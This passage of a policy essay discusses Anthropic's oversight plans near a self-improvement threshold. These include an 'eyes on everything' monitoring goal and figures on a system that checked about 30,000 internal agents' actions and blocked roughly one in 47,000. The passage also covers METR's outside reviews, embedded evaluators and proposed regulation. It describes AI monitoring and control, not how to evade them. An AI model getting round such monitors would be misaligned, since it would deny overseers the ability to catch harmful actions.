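Anthropic's own plans are mainly about security and oversight. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it intends to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. If it is late to recognise that it has crossed the threshold, these protections may also be late. In the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

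Anthropic has a monitoring goal it calls "eyes on everything", under which it would record all critical development activity and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models have harmful aims. It wants its internal testers to be better at defeating its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes combined.

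Some of this monitoring already exists. Business Today reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One system checked the agents' actions before they took effect. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed records afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. AI therefore did nearly all the checking, and the figures don't show how many problems it missed.

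### Giving outsiders the evidence

Outside review is one remedy, but its value depends on the terms. Anthropic could redact the February review or veto its publication, but did neither. It had the same powers over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal report. The reviewers expected different terms in future. By November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers can therefore learn that evidence is missing, but they can't judge it. METR has also published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI.

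Since April, Anthropic's policy has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. This gives management less control over who checks its work.

**Embedded evaluators** could work inside a company continuously instead of reviewing a finished report. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access. They could examine forecasts before the company makes a decision, and notice if its public statements are more confident than its private ones. But under a voluntary arrangement, the company can change the terms, and evaluators who want to keep their access may hesitate to criticise the company.

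Amodei proposes a law requiring embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and audits. It would also set speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI. A speed limit would need an agreed measure of speed, so regulators would face the same measurement problems as Anthropic. Pretraining loss, for example, didn't show the acceleration of 2024.

If companies regularly published figures like Anthropic's, many more people could examine the trend. Besides the automation index, Anthropic has published the share of its AI R&D computing power that goes to safety work (about 6% in one week of July). A fixed schedule would make it harder for companies to release only flattering results. They would still withhold evidence they consider too sensitive, which in METR's assessment was most of the evidence it found important.

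Governments could collect that evidence confidentially. METR has advised the US government to measure how far leading AI developers have automated their research and how much they rely on AI. A government with figures from several companies could see whether a speedup was specific to one of them. It also wouldn't need a company's invitation to check its figures.
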